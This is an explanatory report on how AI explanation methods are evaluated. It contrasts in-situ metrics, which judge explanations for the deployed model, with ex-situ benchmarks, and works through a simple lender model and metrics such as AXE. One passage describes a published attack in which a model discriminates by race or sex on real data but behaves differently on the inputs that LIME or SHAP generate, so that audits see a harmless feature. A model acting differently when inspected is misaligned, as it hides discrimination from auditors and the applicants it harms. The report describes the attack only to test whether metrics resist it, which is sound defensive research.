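# In-situ and ex-situ evaluation of AI explanations: judging an explanation in use versus benchmarking the method that produced it

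## What is being judged when an explanation is evaluated?

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Modern models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at those numbers. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that produce explanations, such as a list of the facts that counted against a loan applicant or a coloured overlay on a medical scan. These explanations can be wrong, so people who rely on them need a way to check them.

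An in-situ metric scores explanations as they stand, for the model in use. An ex-situ metric requires altering that model or using specially built data or models, so it scores the explanation algorithm in general. The terms come from *Unifying VXAI* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025). This review sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and placed each group on one of five levels, according to how far the metric depends on or intervenes in the model and data.

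### The model, the prediction, the method and the explanation

Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "dog", and an engineer runs Grad-CAM to find out why. Grad-CAM is an algorithm that produces a heatmap, a copy of the photograph in which bright colours mark the regions that mattered most for the label. The network is the model, the label is its prediction, Grad-CAM is the explanation method, and the heatmap is the explanation. A heatmap is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (here a pixel or a patch of pixels) a number for its contribution to the prediction.

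Researchers in this field do not agree on terminology. Dembinsky and colleagues call the algorithm the "explanation" and its output the "explanans". This report follows the more common usage, in which the algorithm is the explanation method and its output is the explanation. Their third term, "explanandum", means the thing to be explained. The notation page of their review's website, *Terminology & Notation* from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), defines it as a triple of model, input and output. So a heatmap for the label "dog" does not explain the score that the same network gave to "cat" on the same photograph, and it may no longer hold after the network is retrained.

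Suppose the heatmap is bright over the lawn and dark over the dog. Perhaps the network learned to recognise dogs by grass, because most of the dogs in its training photographs stood on some, and the heatmap accurately shows this flaw. Or the network does use the dog, and Grad-CAM has highlighted the wrong area. Both may have failed, if the network relies on a watermark in the corner that the heatmap misses. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead, since a faulty method can highlight the dog when the network relies on the lawn. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of sound or faulty model with sound or faulty method, and a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. The mistakes lead people to lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that does not.

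In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. One common test is to draw a box around the object in a picture and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. In one of their pictures, a cabbage butterfly sat on a leaf, and their method gave weight to both. This measure would treat the weight on the leaf as an error, yet the leaf may have contributed to the network's output. They turned to mathematical requirements instead of empirical tests.

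*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) shows that explanations of a defective model can look much like those of a sound one. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping the labels on 10 percent of the training pictures. They then compared its heatmaps for the mislabelled pictures with heatmaps for the same pictures from a network trained on correct labels. On a standard index of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. The methods may still be sound, because the two networks may well have used many of the same pixels. But a person could hardly have found the defect by looking at the heatmaps, and participants in the accompanying study relied overwhelmingly on the model's predictions instead.

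### Fidelity and plausibility

People judge explanations such as heatmaps by two different standards, fidelity and plausibility. Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard statement of the difference. Its example of plausibility without fidelity is a text generator that learns from human-written justifications and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. The sentences will read well, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model computed.

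Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge would have been more wary of an obviously silly explanation.

Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as requiring an explanation to be both correct, so that what it contains did drive the output, and complete, so that nothing important is missing. They treat the two as one requirement because an explanation that fails either one misrepresents the model. Some authors use the word more narrowly, to mean how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. This is a weaker requirement, since two quite different rules can give the same predictions.

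Fidelity is hard to check because there is usually no true explanation to compare against. An engineer with access to the network can list every multiplication it performed, but the list is far too long to be an explanation, and there is no known correct way to reduce it to a few numbers per feature. People cannot write the true explanation by hand either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and labels from people who do not understand it record what the model ought to have used. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) still treats the absence of true explanations as the central problem, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a metric meant to work without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*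 (2026) notes that researchers studying language models also have to use proxies for fidelity, which rest on different assumptions.

These stand-ins can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each criterion into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

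A deeper reason for the missing answer key is that "the contribution of a feature" has no single meaning. A contribution is always relative to something. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. Even with the baseline fixed, the answer can remain open. They give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole rise to the first number, because that number determines the output all along the straight line from baseline to input. A rival method switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which attributes half the rise to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either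 answer "somewhat subjective".

Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that traces the differences between methods to choices about the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, and three other aspects of construction. It concludes that no feature attribution is free of such assumptions. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Some of that disagreement is error, but some must arise because the methods answer different questions. A metric that ignores this will give a low score to an explanation that correctly answers a different question from the one the metric tests.

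### A lender's model

For a worked example it helps to have a model so simple that the true explanation is not in doubt. Let a lender score loan applicants with

f = 4·x1 + x3.

The lender's records hold a second feature, x2, which always equals x1 in the data, as if the same income figure were stored in two columns. The model does not use x2. An applicant with the values (1, 1, 1) gets a score of 4 + 1 = 5. The baseline is an applicant with all zeros, a common choice, whose score is 0. Here are two candidate explanations of the 5 points.

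| Feature | Applicant's value | Coefficient in the model | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Explanation A is true of the model and explanation B is not. Practitioners explain a linear model such as this one by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives (4, 0, 1). The two methods that disagreed about the smaller of two numbers agree here, because each feature adds its points independently. B also breaks a requirement, discussed by Sundararajan and colleagues, that a feature the function does not depend on must get zero.

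*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing attributions when features are correlated. One replaces the missing features without regard to the known ones, so it credits only the features the model uses. The other estimates them from the known features, so x2 gets some credit because anyone who knows x2 also knows x1. If every feature averages zero across applicants and x3 varies independently of the other two, the second method gives (2, 2, 1). Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they found that different choices worked better in their two cases, credit risk and biological discovery. The definition of fidelity above refers to the model, so A is the standard here. B is wrong under either method because it gives x1 no credit.

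A loan officer could still judge B a good explanation because it names income, which the officer would expect to see. Its fault becomes apparent when the applicant acts on it and disputes the entry in the x2 column, which the model never uses.

### Tests with people and automatic metrics

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three types of evaluation that the field still uses, which differ in who or what does the judging. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their work with the explanations. For example, doctors make diagnoses, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit laypeople at lower cost. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or try to predict the model's output from an input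 and its explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, and a computer instead calculates a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation contains.

Dembinsky and colleagues group the first two as "human-grounded" and review only the third. The terms "in-situ" and "ex-situ" therefore distinguish two kinds of automatic metric, and "in-situ" does not mean a trial with users in a workplace.

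Doshi-Velez and Kim rate application-grounded studies highly because they test directly whether the system does the job people built it for. This is a fair argument about usefulness but not about fidelity, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve. The system would therefore score well in a study of user performance, even though its highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

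Because of such problems, Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose using mainly algorithmic tests for the part of a system that generates explanations and reserving user studies for how the system presents them. They also warn that the quality of the underlying model can skew an evaluation's results, which researchers rarely take into account.

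Automatic metrics are easy to run and repeat, but each needs its own justification. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation being evaluated, but much of the field uses them without that validation. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, reports that 44.1% of practitioners say a main bottleneck is not knowing how to check the quality of explanations. It also says that they don't use the existing metrics because nobody has shown that these matter for their work.

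### Judging a method and judging one of its outputs

The idea that a method and its outputs should be evaluated separately is older than the terms in-situ and ex-situ. *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec, 2018) lists the properties of explanation methods separately from those of individual explanations, and the textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* reproduces both lists. The list for methods covers the form of explanation a method can produce, how far it relies on the model's internals, the range of models it works with, and how much computation it needs. The list for individual explanations includes fidelity, stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), and how well people understand the explanation.

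Their split sorts properties, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues' levels sort tests, so the two do not match exactly. Researchers can examine a method almost only through the explanations it produces, so most metrics bear on both. Stability, for example, is on the list for individual explanations, but when two nearly identical applicants get very different explanations, the cause may be random sampling inside the method.

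It is harder to infer from a method's general performance whether a single explanation is right. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose grading the degree of fidelity, either for a particular model and task or for a region of inputs, down to a single input. A software company choosing a method for its product can use the first kind of grade. But the applicant who scored 5 has received one explanation, and a method that is right for most applicants may still have produced B for this one.

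## Where is the line between in-situ and ex-situ drawn?

Whether a metric is in-situ or ex-situ depends on what an evaluator has to do to run it. Dembinsky and colleagues arrived at this division by collecting previously proposed metrics and looking at what each one requires.

### How the review gathered its metrics

Keyword searches find few of these metrics because researchers usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods and share no vocabulary for them. A Google Scholar search for "XAI" (explainable AI) also returns over 200,000 results. The reviewers therefore searched three databases for earlier surveys, most recently on 15 January 2025, and followed the references in those surveys to the papers that first proposed each metric. They looked at 1,459 papers and kept 362, of which 6 came directly from the database search, 317 from following references, and the rest from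 a manual search.

The reviewers kept a paper only if it proposed a metric or a variant of one. Their counts therefore show how often researchers proposed a variation on an idea, and are weak evidence of how often anyone uses it. They also did not look for later papers that cite the ones they found, so they may have missed some of the newest metrics.

The 362 papers contained more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in a setting or a dataset. The reviewers merged metrics that work alike into the 41 groups and discarded four that they judged unsuitable. One of the four rated a heatmap by how closely it resembled the original picture, so a method could score well by returning the picture itself.

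Each group has a place on three dimensions. One is the quality that the metric tests. Besides fidelity and plausibility, the review lists five:

- parsimony: the explanation is short;
- coverage: every case gets an explanation;
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations;
- consistency: the same case gets the same explanation each time;
- efficiency: the method runs quickly and on many kinds of model.

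Another dimension is the type of explanation: feature attributions, examples, higher-level concepts such as visual patterns, simple models that imitate a complicated one, and written justifications. The remaining dimension, which the review calls contextuality, is the five-level scale that includes the in-situ/ex-situ division.

### The five levels of contextuality

| Level | Name in the review | What the evaluator does | Example | Groups | Papers |
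|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Explanans-Centric | Examines the explanation, at most alongside the raw input, without using the model | Measuring the explanation's size | 13 | 124 |
| II | Model Observation | Uses the model's outputs or internal activations | Checking that a suggested change to the input does change the prediction | 13 | 150 |
| III | Input Intervention | Changes the input and observes how the prediction or explanation changes | Removing features in the order in which the explanation ranks them | 7 | 118 |
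| IV | Model Intervention | Changes the model, for instance by retraining it or randomising its parameters | Retraining without the features that explanations rank highest | 6 | 25 |
| V | A Priori Constrained | Needs particular data, model architectures or experimental set-ups | Comparing explanations with a model whose workings are known | 2 | 131 |

The last column adds up the papers the review lists for each group, so a paper that proposed several metrics counts several times. The 33 groups in Levels I to III are in-situ, and the 8 in Levels IV and V are ex-situ.

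The lender's model, f = 4·x1 + x3, can illustrate all five levels. At level I, an evaluator might count the features that an explanation names. Explanation A, which is true, names x1 and x3, and explanation B, which is false, names x2 and x3, so both get the same score.

For level II, suppose the lender approves any score of 3 or more. The applicant, who scored 5, might receive the explanation by example that the lender would have refused the loan if x1 had been 0. The evaluator enters that altered application into the model and gets a score of 1, which confirms it. This is still observation, because the altered application is the explanation itself and the evaluator has changed nothing else.

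At level III the evaluator makes the changes, for instance by setting an explanation's top-ranked feature to 0 and recording the new score. At level IV the evaluator deletes that feature from the records of all past applicants and trains a new model on the remaining data. Checking A and B against the model's coefficients, as in the earlier example, is a level V test, which works only because this model is simple enough to read.

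The line falls between levels III and IV because level IV no longer tests the deployed model. An evaluator who changes an application still records how the lender's own model responds to it. A retrained model may rely on different features, so its accuracy is poor evidence of why the original model gave this applicant 5 points. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge in their entry on retraining tests that these tests do not directly assess the original explanation for a particular case, and instead measure how informative the features chosen by a method are on average.

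The reviewers nevertheless describe a gradual shift from in-situ to ex-situ. They formed the five levels by grouping the metrics they had collected according to similar technical demands, not from a prior theory. They consider the levels comprehensive for now because every metric in the survey fits one of them. This is weak support, since they built the levels from the same metrics. Metrics invented since the survey would be a better test.

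The levels also mix two criteria. Levels I to IV are ordered by how much the evaluator interferes, from not at all, to changing the input, to changing the model. A level V test may involve no interference, but it ranks highest because of what the evaluator must have before starting, such as a dataset in which the right explanations are known.

Counting groups, 33 in-situ against 8 ex-situ, understates how common ex-situ testing is. Eight of the in-situ groups rest on a single paper each, and no ex-situ group does. The largest group, with 119 papers, is at level V and covers comparisons with datasets that include reference explanations. Ex-situ metrics make up a fifth of the groups but more than a quarter of the entries in the paper count.

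### Which qualities each level can test

Fidelity is the only quality with metrics at all five levels. Of the 18 groups that test it directly, 2 are at level I, 6 at level II, 4 at level III, 4 at level IV and 2 at level V. The six groups for continuity are all at levels III and IV, because testing whether a small change disturbs an explanation requires making the change. The metrics for coverage, consistency and efficiency are all at levels I and II.

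Almost all the metrics for parsimony and plausibility are also at levels I and II. The exception is at level V, where people have annotated some datasets with what they considered the reason for each label. Comparing explanations with these annotations mainly tests plausibility.

An evaluator who cannot work with the model directly can therefore still find a metric for each of the seven qualities. Ex-situ metrics cover only three, and six of the eight ex-situ groups test fidelity, so the choice between in-situ and ex-situ matters most for fidelity and to a lesser extent for continuity.

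A metric listed at a level does not necessarily work well there. One of the two groups of level I metrics listed under fidelity tests whether the changes an explanation suggests are feasible. For example, a loan applicant cannot become younger. This is worth checking, but the test does not use the model, so it can hardly establish what drove the model's output.

### What the claim about deployment means

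According to the review, ex-situ evaluations support the benchmarking of methods, but "only In-Situ metrics inform the quality of explanations in their specific deployment context". This claim is about what a score describes, and the same in-situ metric can be used across industries and applications. An evaluator can remove features from a loan application, a medical scan or a sentence, and in each case the result describes the explanations of the model that processed it.

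An in-situ metric also does not require a deployed model. A researcher can run one on a network that exists only in a laboratory to learn about that network's explanations. A bank that wants to know about its own explanations has to run the metric on its own model and applicants.

The claim limits ex-situ metrics more than in-situ ones. Researchers can still use in-situ metrics to compare methods by averaging the scores of many explanations. But if the claim is right, the applicant who scored 5 cannot use a retraining test to find out whether their own explanation is right.

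Dembinsky and colleagues state the claim as part of their framework and don't test it experimentally, since their review classifies metrics without running them. The claim follows almost directly from the definitions if it is only about what each score describes. But only experiments can show whether a method that does well on an ex-situ benchmark also tends to explain a deployed model well. Their practical advice is accordingly mild. They say that metrics from the higher levels typically interest researchers who are evaluating a method in general, and that level V metrics are usually less suitable for practitioners with a fixed application.

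The word "context" can be confusing here because it has several meanings. A metric with high contextuality places heavy requirements on the model or data, so it is less informative about the context in which people use the explanations. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting metrics, uses "evaluation context" to mean the model architecture, the type of data and whether the evaluation is local or global. In that sense, every metric has a context, even one that runs only on artificial data.

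### Where the two terms come from

The abstract of Dembinsky and colleagues' June 2025 preprint named "evaluation contextuality" as one of three dimensions. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026 describes the levels of this dimension as a shift from in-situ to ex-situ, which a footnote translates as "in place" and "off site". DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, a page on the review's website, defines the same five levels without either term. The framework therefore classifies evaluations by level, and "in-situ" and "ex-situ" are shorthand for two ranges of levels. It is more informative to report a result's level as well, since a word count and a perturbation test are both in-situ.

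### Distinctions that look similar

Researchers often divide explanations into local ones, which give the reasons for a single prediction, and global ones, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole. This division does not match the one between in-situ and ex-situ evaluation. A decision tree that imitates an entire network is a global explanation, but an evaluator who compares its outputs with the network's is using an in-situ metric of level II. Known-answer benchmarks are ex-situ, yet they often score heatmaps of individual pictures, which are local explanations. The reviewers do not sort metrics into local and global because an evaluator can adapt most of them to either use, for instance by averaging the scores of many local explanations.

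Another common division separates post-hoc explanations from built-in ones. Grad-CAM is post-hoc because an engineer applies it to a network that is already trained. Some models instead produce an explanation alongside each prediction by design. Dembinsky and colleagues see a loose parallel with their levels, since both orderings run from what is intrinsic to what someone applies from outside. The parallel is limited because "post-hoc" describes how an explanation is produced, not how it can be evaluated. An evaluator can measure the size of a Grad-CAM heatmap, at level I, as easily as that of a built-in explanation.

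Both terms apply only to automatic metrics, so a trial with doctors is neither in-situ nor ex-situ, even if it takes place in the hospital that uses the system. The terms don't separate field studies from laboratory studies, although the Latin also suggests that distinction.

Earlier schemes sort evaluations by what they are about. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) surveyed more than 300 papers and identified twelve properties of a good explanation, which Sokol and Vogt list under content, presentation and recipient. One of the twelve is again called "context", which here means how relevant an explanation is to a particular user. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) classifies measurements by whether they address explanation as a cognitive process, a product or a social process. An evaluator who knows only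 that a metric concerns the product, or that it measures correctness, cannot tell whether running it requires a second model. Measuring the product can seem close to in-situ evaluation because the product is the explanation somebody receives, but a retraining test also starts from such products.

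## What can be measured without changing the input or the model?

Metrics of levels I and II leave the input and the model unchanged, so an evaluator can calculate many of them from saved records and predictions, which takes little compute.

### Size

The simplest level I metric counts the features whose attribution is not zero, or is above some threshold. For other types of explanation, evaluators count the rules in a rule set, the leaves of a decision tree or the words in a written justification. Because a count depends on the threshold, some researchers use entropy instead, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads its weight. The evaluator divides the absolute value of each attribution by the total to get shares p1, p2 and so on, and then computes

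H = −(p1·ln p1 + p2·ln p2 + ...).

H is 0 when one feature has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads out. In the lender example, the true explanation A is (4, 0, 1). Its shares are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so H is 0.50. The false explanation B, (0, 4, 1), has the same shares in a different order, so it has the same H. The attribution (2, 2, 1), which splits the credit between the two income columns, has an H of 1.05. By this metric it is worse than B, although B gives x1 no credit.

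Short explanations are easier to read, so Dembinsky and colleagues list size under parsimony rather than fidelity. But people who see a size score next to a fidelity score may assume that better scores on both mean a better explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They took explanations from four methods, damaged them by adding noise or shuffling their values, and recorded how often each metric gave the intact version the better score. Entropy did so in 32% of comparisons and the Gini index, another measure of concentration, in 35%. Guessing would have achieved 50%. The two metrics probably did worse because noise tends to inflate some feature at random, which concentrates the explanation and so improves its score.

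### Distance and validity of counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered input for which, according to the explanation, the model would have decided differently. Evaluators commonly measure how far it is from the original input, for instance by adding up the changes to all the features:

distance(x, z) = |x1 − z1| + |x2 − z2| + |x3 − z3|.

They may also count how many features changed. Both are level I metrics. Validity, a level II metric, is the share of counterfactuals for which the model gives the other decision.

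The lender approves scores of 3 or more, and the applicant (1, 1, 1) scored 5. Here are four candidates for a counterfactual that would have led to a refusal.

| Counterfactual | Model's score | Valid? | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1, 1) | 2.6 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | No | 1 | 1 |

The first candidate has the best distance, but no such applicant could appear in the lender's records, where x1 and x2 are always equal. Of the three valid candidates, only (0, 0, 1) has equal values for x1 and x2, and it is the furthest away. It would score better on another group of level I metrics, which measure how closely a counterfactual resembles real data. Many methods also search for the nearest counterfactual, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a metric a method has already optimised may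 no longer be a reliable check on its results.

Validity is a much stronger test. The last row of the table shows that changing x2 alone has no effect, which contradicts any explanation that attributes the approval to x2. The test can show this because the counterfactual is a new input, with a combination of values that no real applicant has. A feature attribution such as B does not provide an input to test.

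### Agreement with a surrogate, and across repeated runs

Researchers call a simple model that imitates a complicated one a surrogate. The usual metric is

agreement = (records on which both models give the same output) / (all records).

Suppose somebody explains the lender's model with the surrogate g = 4·x2 + x3. The surrogate agrees with the original on every record, so it scores 100%, but it uses a column that the original never uses. The review has a separate group of metrics for this problem, in which the evaluator applies the same attribution method to both models and checks whether the same features rank highest. The result depends on the attribution method. One of the two methods that Chen and colleagues compared would give (2, 2, 1) for both models, so the check would find no difference.

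Running an explanation method several times on the same prediction tests its consistency. LIME, a widely used attribution method, makes random variations of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its attributions can differ between runs because each run uses different variations. An evaluator can report the variance of each feature's attribution across runs, or the share of runs with identical results. Large differences are a good reason for distrust, since contradictory explanations of one prediction can't all be right. But consistency is weak evidence of fidelity, because a program that returned the same explanation for every prediction would get a perfect score.

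### Agreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against denial in another.

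The interviewees mostly did not mind if the numbers differed, because different methods use different scales. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. The researchers turned these concerns into six metrics, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k.

For A and B, feature agreement is 0 when k is 1 and one half when k is 2.

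Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Feature agreement would not have helped them, since it measures how much two explanations conflict without showing which, if either, is wrong.

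Nineteen of the papers in the review propose some version of a test that treats agreement between explanation methods as confirmation. Dembinsky and colleagues cite an objection by Kumar and colleagues (2020) that methods may share a bias or an assumption, so one cannot validate another. For example, LIME and SHAP (which averages over the orders in which features can be switched on) both query the model on artificial inputs, so strange model behavior on those inputs could distort both explanations.

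Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much they disagree. Greater agreement may spare users some confusion, but it is then partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

### AXE: predicting the model's outputs from the top features

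*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a more direct use of the model's outputs. Its metric, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict what the model does. The researchers designed it around three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the metric should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- Model relativism: the metric should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
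- On-manifold evaluation: a score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike real data.

The third principle is the most contentious, since it rules out most perturbation tests. The researchers argue that these tests share assumptions with some of the methods they are meant to evaluate. LIME, for instance, fits its attributions to the model's outputs on artificial inputs near the original, so a metric that measures the same fit will favour LIME.

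AXE has two settings, the number of top features n and the number of neighbours k. It works as follows:

1. Take one record and find the n features with the largest attributions in its explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Ignore all the other columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k records that are closest to this one in the remaining columns.
4. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for this record.
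5. Repeat this for every record. The score is the share of records for which the prediction was right.

The predictions in step 4 are of the model's outputs, not the correct answers, so the model's mistakes count as part of its behaviour. An evaluator can avoid choosing n by trying every value and taking the area under the resulting curve. AXE seems to fit level II because it involves observing the model only on existing data.

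In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods gave conflicting explanations. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index against the diagnosis, while LIME counted it in favour. With four features and five neighbours, the AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for plain gradients. This means the network had also classed as diabetic all five neighbours found using SHAP's top four features, but only two of the five found using those of plain gradients. The scores do not show which method was right about body mass index, because AXE ignores whether a feature counts for or against a prediction.

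The main experiment used an attack that other researchers published in 2019, in which a model discriminates by race or sex on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The resulting explanations name a harmless feature, or "foil". The AXE researchers recreated ten such models using one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. They wrote explanations by hand that ranked either the protected feature or a foil as most important, and checked which kind each metric scored higher.

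AXE scored the true explanations higher for all ten models, while two perturbation tests together did so only half the time. One test changes the top-ranked features, which should change the output a lot, and it failed for three models. The other changes the lowest-ranked features, which should change the output little, and it failed for seven.

This is good evidence that AXE resists that particular attack. But the foils were much poorer predictors of the models' outputs, scoring between 0.680 and 0.765, while the true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000. A foil that closely tracked the protected feature would have been a harder test, but the experiment did not include one. AXE is also biased towards methods that search for the features that best predict the outputs of neighbouring records. Such a method would score very well whether or not the model used those features.

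*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the three principles to a Rashomon set, a collection of models that make similar predictions in different ways. If a bank has several equally accurate models, explanations could help it choose one that does not rely on a protected feature, but only if they show how the models differ.

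The follow-up paper argues that many comparisons with a reference explanation hide these differences. For example, a metric that compares only the order and signs of the features gives an explanation the same score whether the linear model's coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3. The follow-up reports the same experimental results as the 2025 paper, so it adds an interpretation but no new evidence.

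Rawal and colleagues' conclusion that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is too strong as a general claim. AXE's only information about a model is the model's outputs on the dataset, so any explanation gets the same score for two models that give the same outputs there. The lender's model and the surrogate 4·x2 + x3 are such a pair. Model relativism calls for different explanations, because the lender's model uses x1 and the surrogate uses x2. Only inputs in which x1 and x2 differ could show this, and on-manifold evaluation excludes them. Model relativism and on-manifold evaluation do not conflict in the experiment, because the deceptive models use the protected feature on all realistic inputs.

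### Rebuilding the model's predictions from its explanations

AXE uses only the ranking of the features, whereas Selbæk and Hammer use the attributions themselves. They reason that if explanations describe how a model uses its features, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from the explanations.

For each feature, they draw a curve that shows how much the feature adds to the prediction at each of its values. Two of the four methods they tested produce such curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets the feature to a given value in every record and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in the prediction over many narrow intervals of the feature. The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, explain one record at a time. For these, the researchers sorted the records into 20 bins by the feature's value and averaged the attributions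 in each bin. The rebuilt predictor adds up the curves:

g(x) = constant + c1(x1) + c2(x2) + ...

Apart from the constant, they fit nothing, so that a clever fitting procedure cannot make up for a poor explanation. The score is R², computed on records that were not used to produce the explanations:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between g and the model) / (sum of squared differences between the model and its average output).

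A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The study covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and 4 kinds of model, with repeated random splits of the data. As a control, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but removed their connection to the feature. These are the average scores on the real datasets.

| Method | Intact explanations | Shuffled explanations |
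|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The collapse after shuffling shows that the score depends on what the explanations contain. The ranking of the methods is less certain. When the researchers allowed one fitted multiplier per feature, LIME's score rose to 0.762, which means much of its problem was that its effects were too small. SHAP's lead over PDP shrank from 0.096 to 0.018. With the same adjustment, curves made by averaging the model's own predictions in each bin, without using any explanation, scored 0.781. SHAP, ALE and PDP scored higher than this control, though the difference for ALE was not statistically significant, and LIME scored lower.

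The ranking also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, PDP curves add up to the best approximation possible with a sum of single-feature curves. Consistent with this, SHAP scored slightly below PDP on all five synthetic datasets with independent features. On the real datasets, whose features are correlated, SHAP scored higher on 12 of 13. A company therefore cannot assume that the best method on someone else's data will be the best on its own.

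In the experiment with damaged explanations, the rebuilt predictor gave the intact version the better score in 96.7% of comparisons. The best existing metric, a perturbation test, did so in 98.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment may have favoured the new metric somewhat, because the researchers damaged the same curves they use to rebuild the predictions.

The metric also cannot measure whether an explanation shows how features interact, because it only adds up separate curves. It pools the explanations of many records, so it can show that SHAP describes a lender's model well overall, but not whether one applicant's explanation is right.

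Selbæk and Hammer warn against evaluating SHAP by averaging the total attributions of nearby records to predict a new record's output. SHAP's attributions for a record always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so the prediction would be the same however the method had divided each total among the features. Invented attributions with the right totals would score just as well. A and B both add up to 5, so they would get the same score.

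### Why A and B tie

The better metrics also give A and B the same score. Suppose one method explains every applicant as A does, crediting x1 with four times its value, and another does the same with x2, as B does. With n set to 1, AXE finds neighbours by x1 for the first method and by x2 for the second. The two columns are identical, so the neighbours and the score are the same, as they are for every other n and k. The rebuilt predictors, 4·x1 + x3 and 4·x2 + x3, both match the model on every record and score a perfect 1. So does 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, which comes from the attribution that splits the credit between x1 and x2.

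Any metric that uses only the lender's records, the model's outputs on them and the explanation must give A and B the same score, unless it treats a feature differently because of its name. This is because swapping the x1 and x2 columns turns A into B but changes neither the records nor the outputs.

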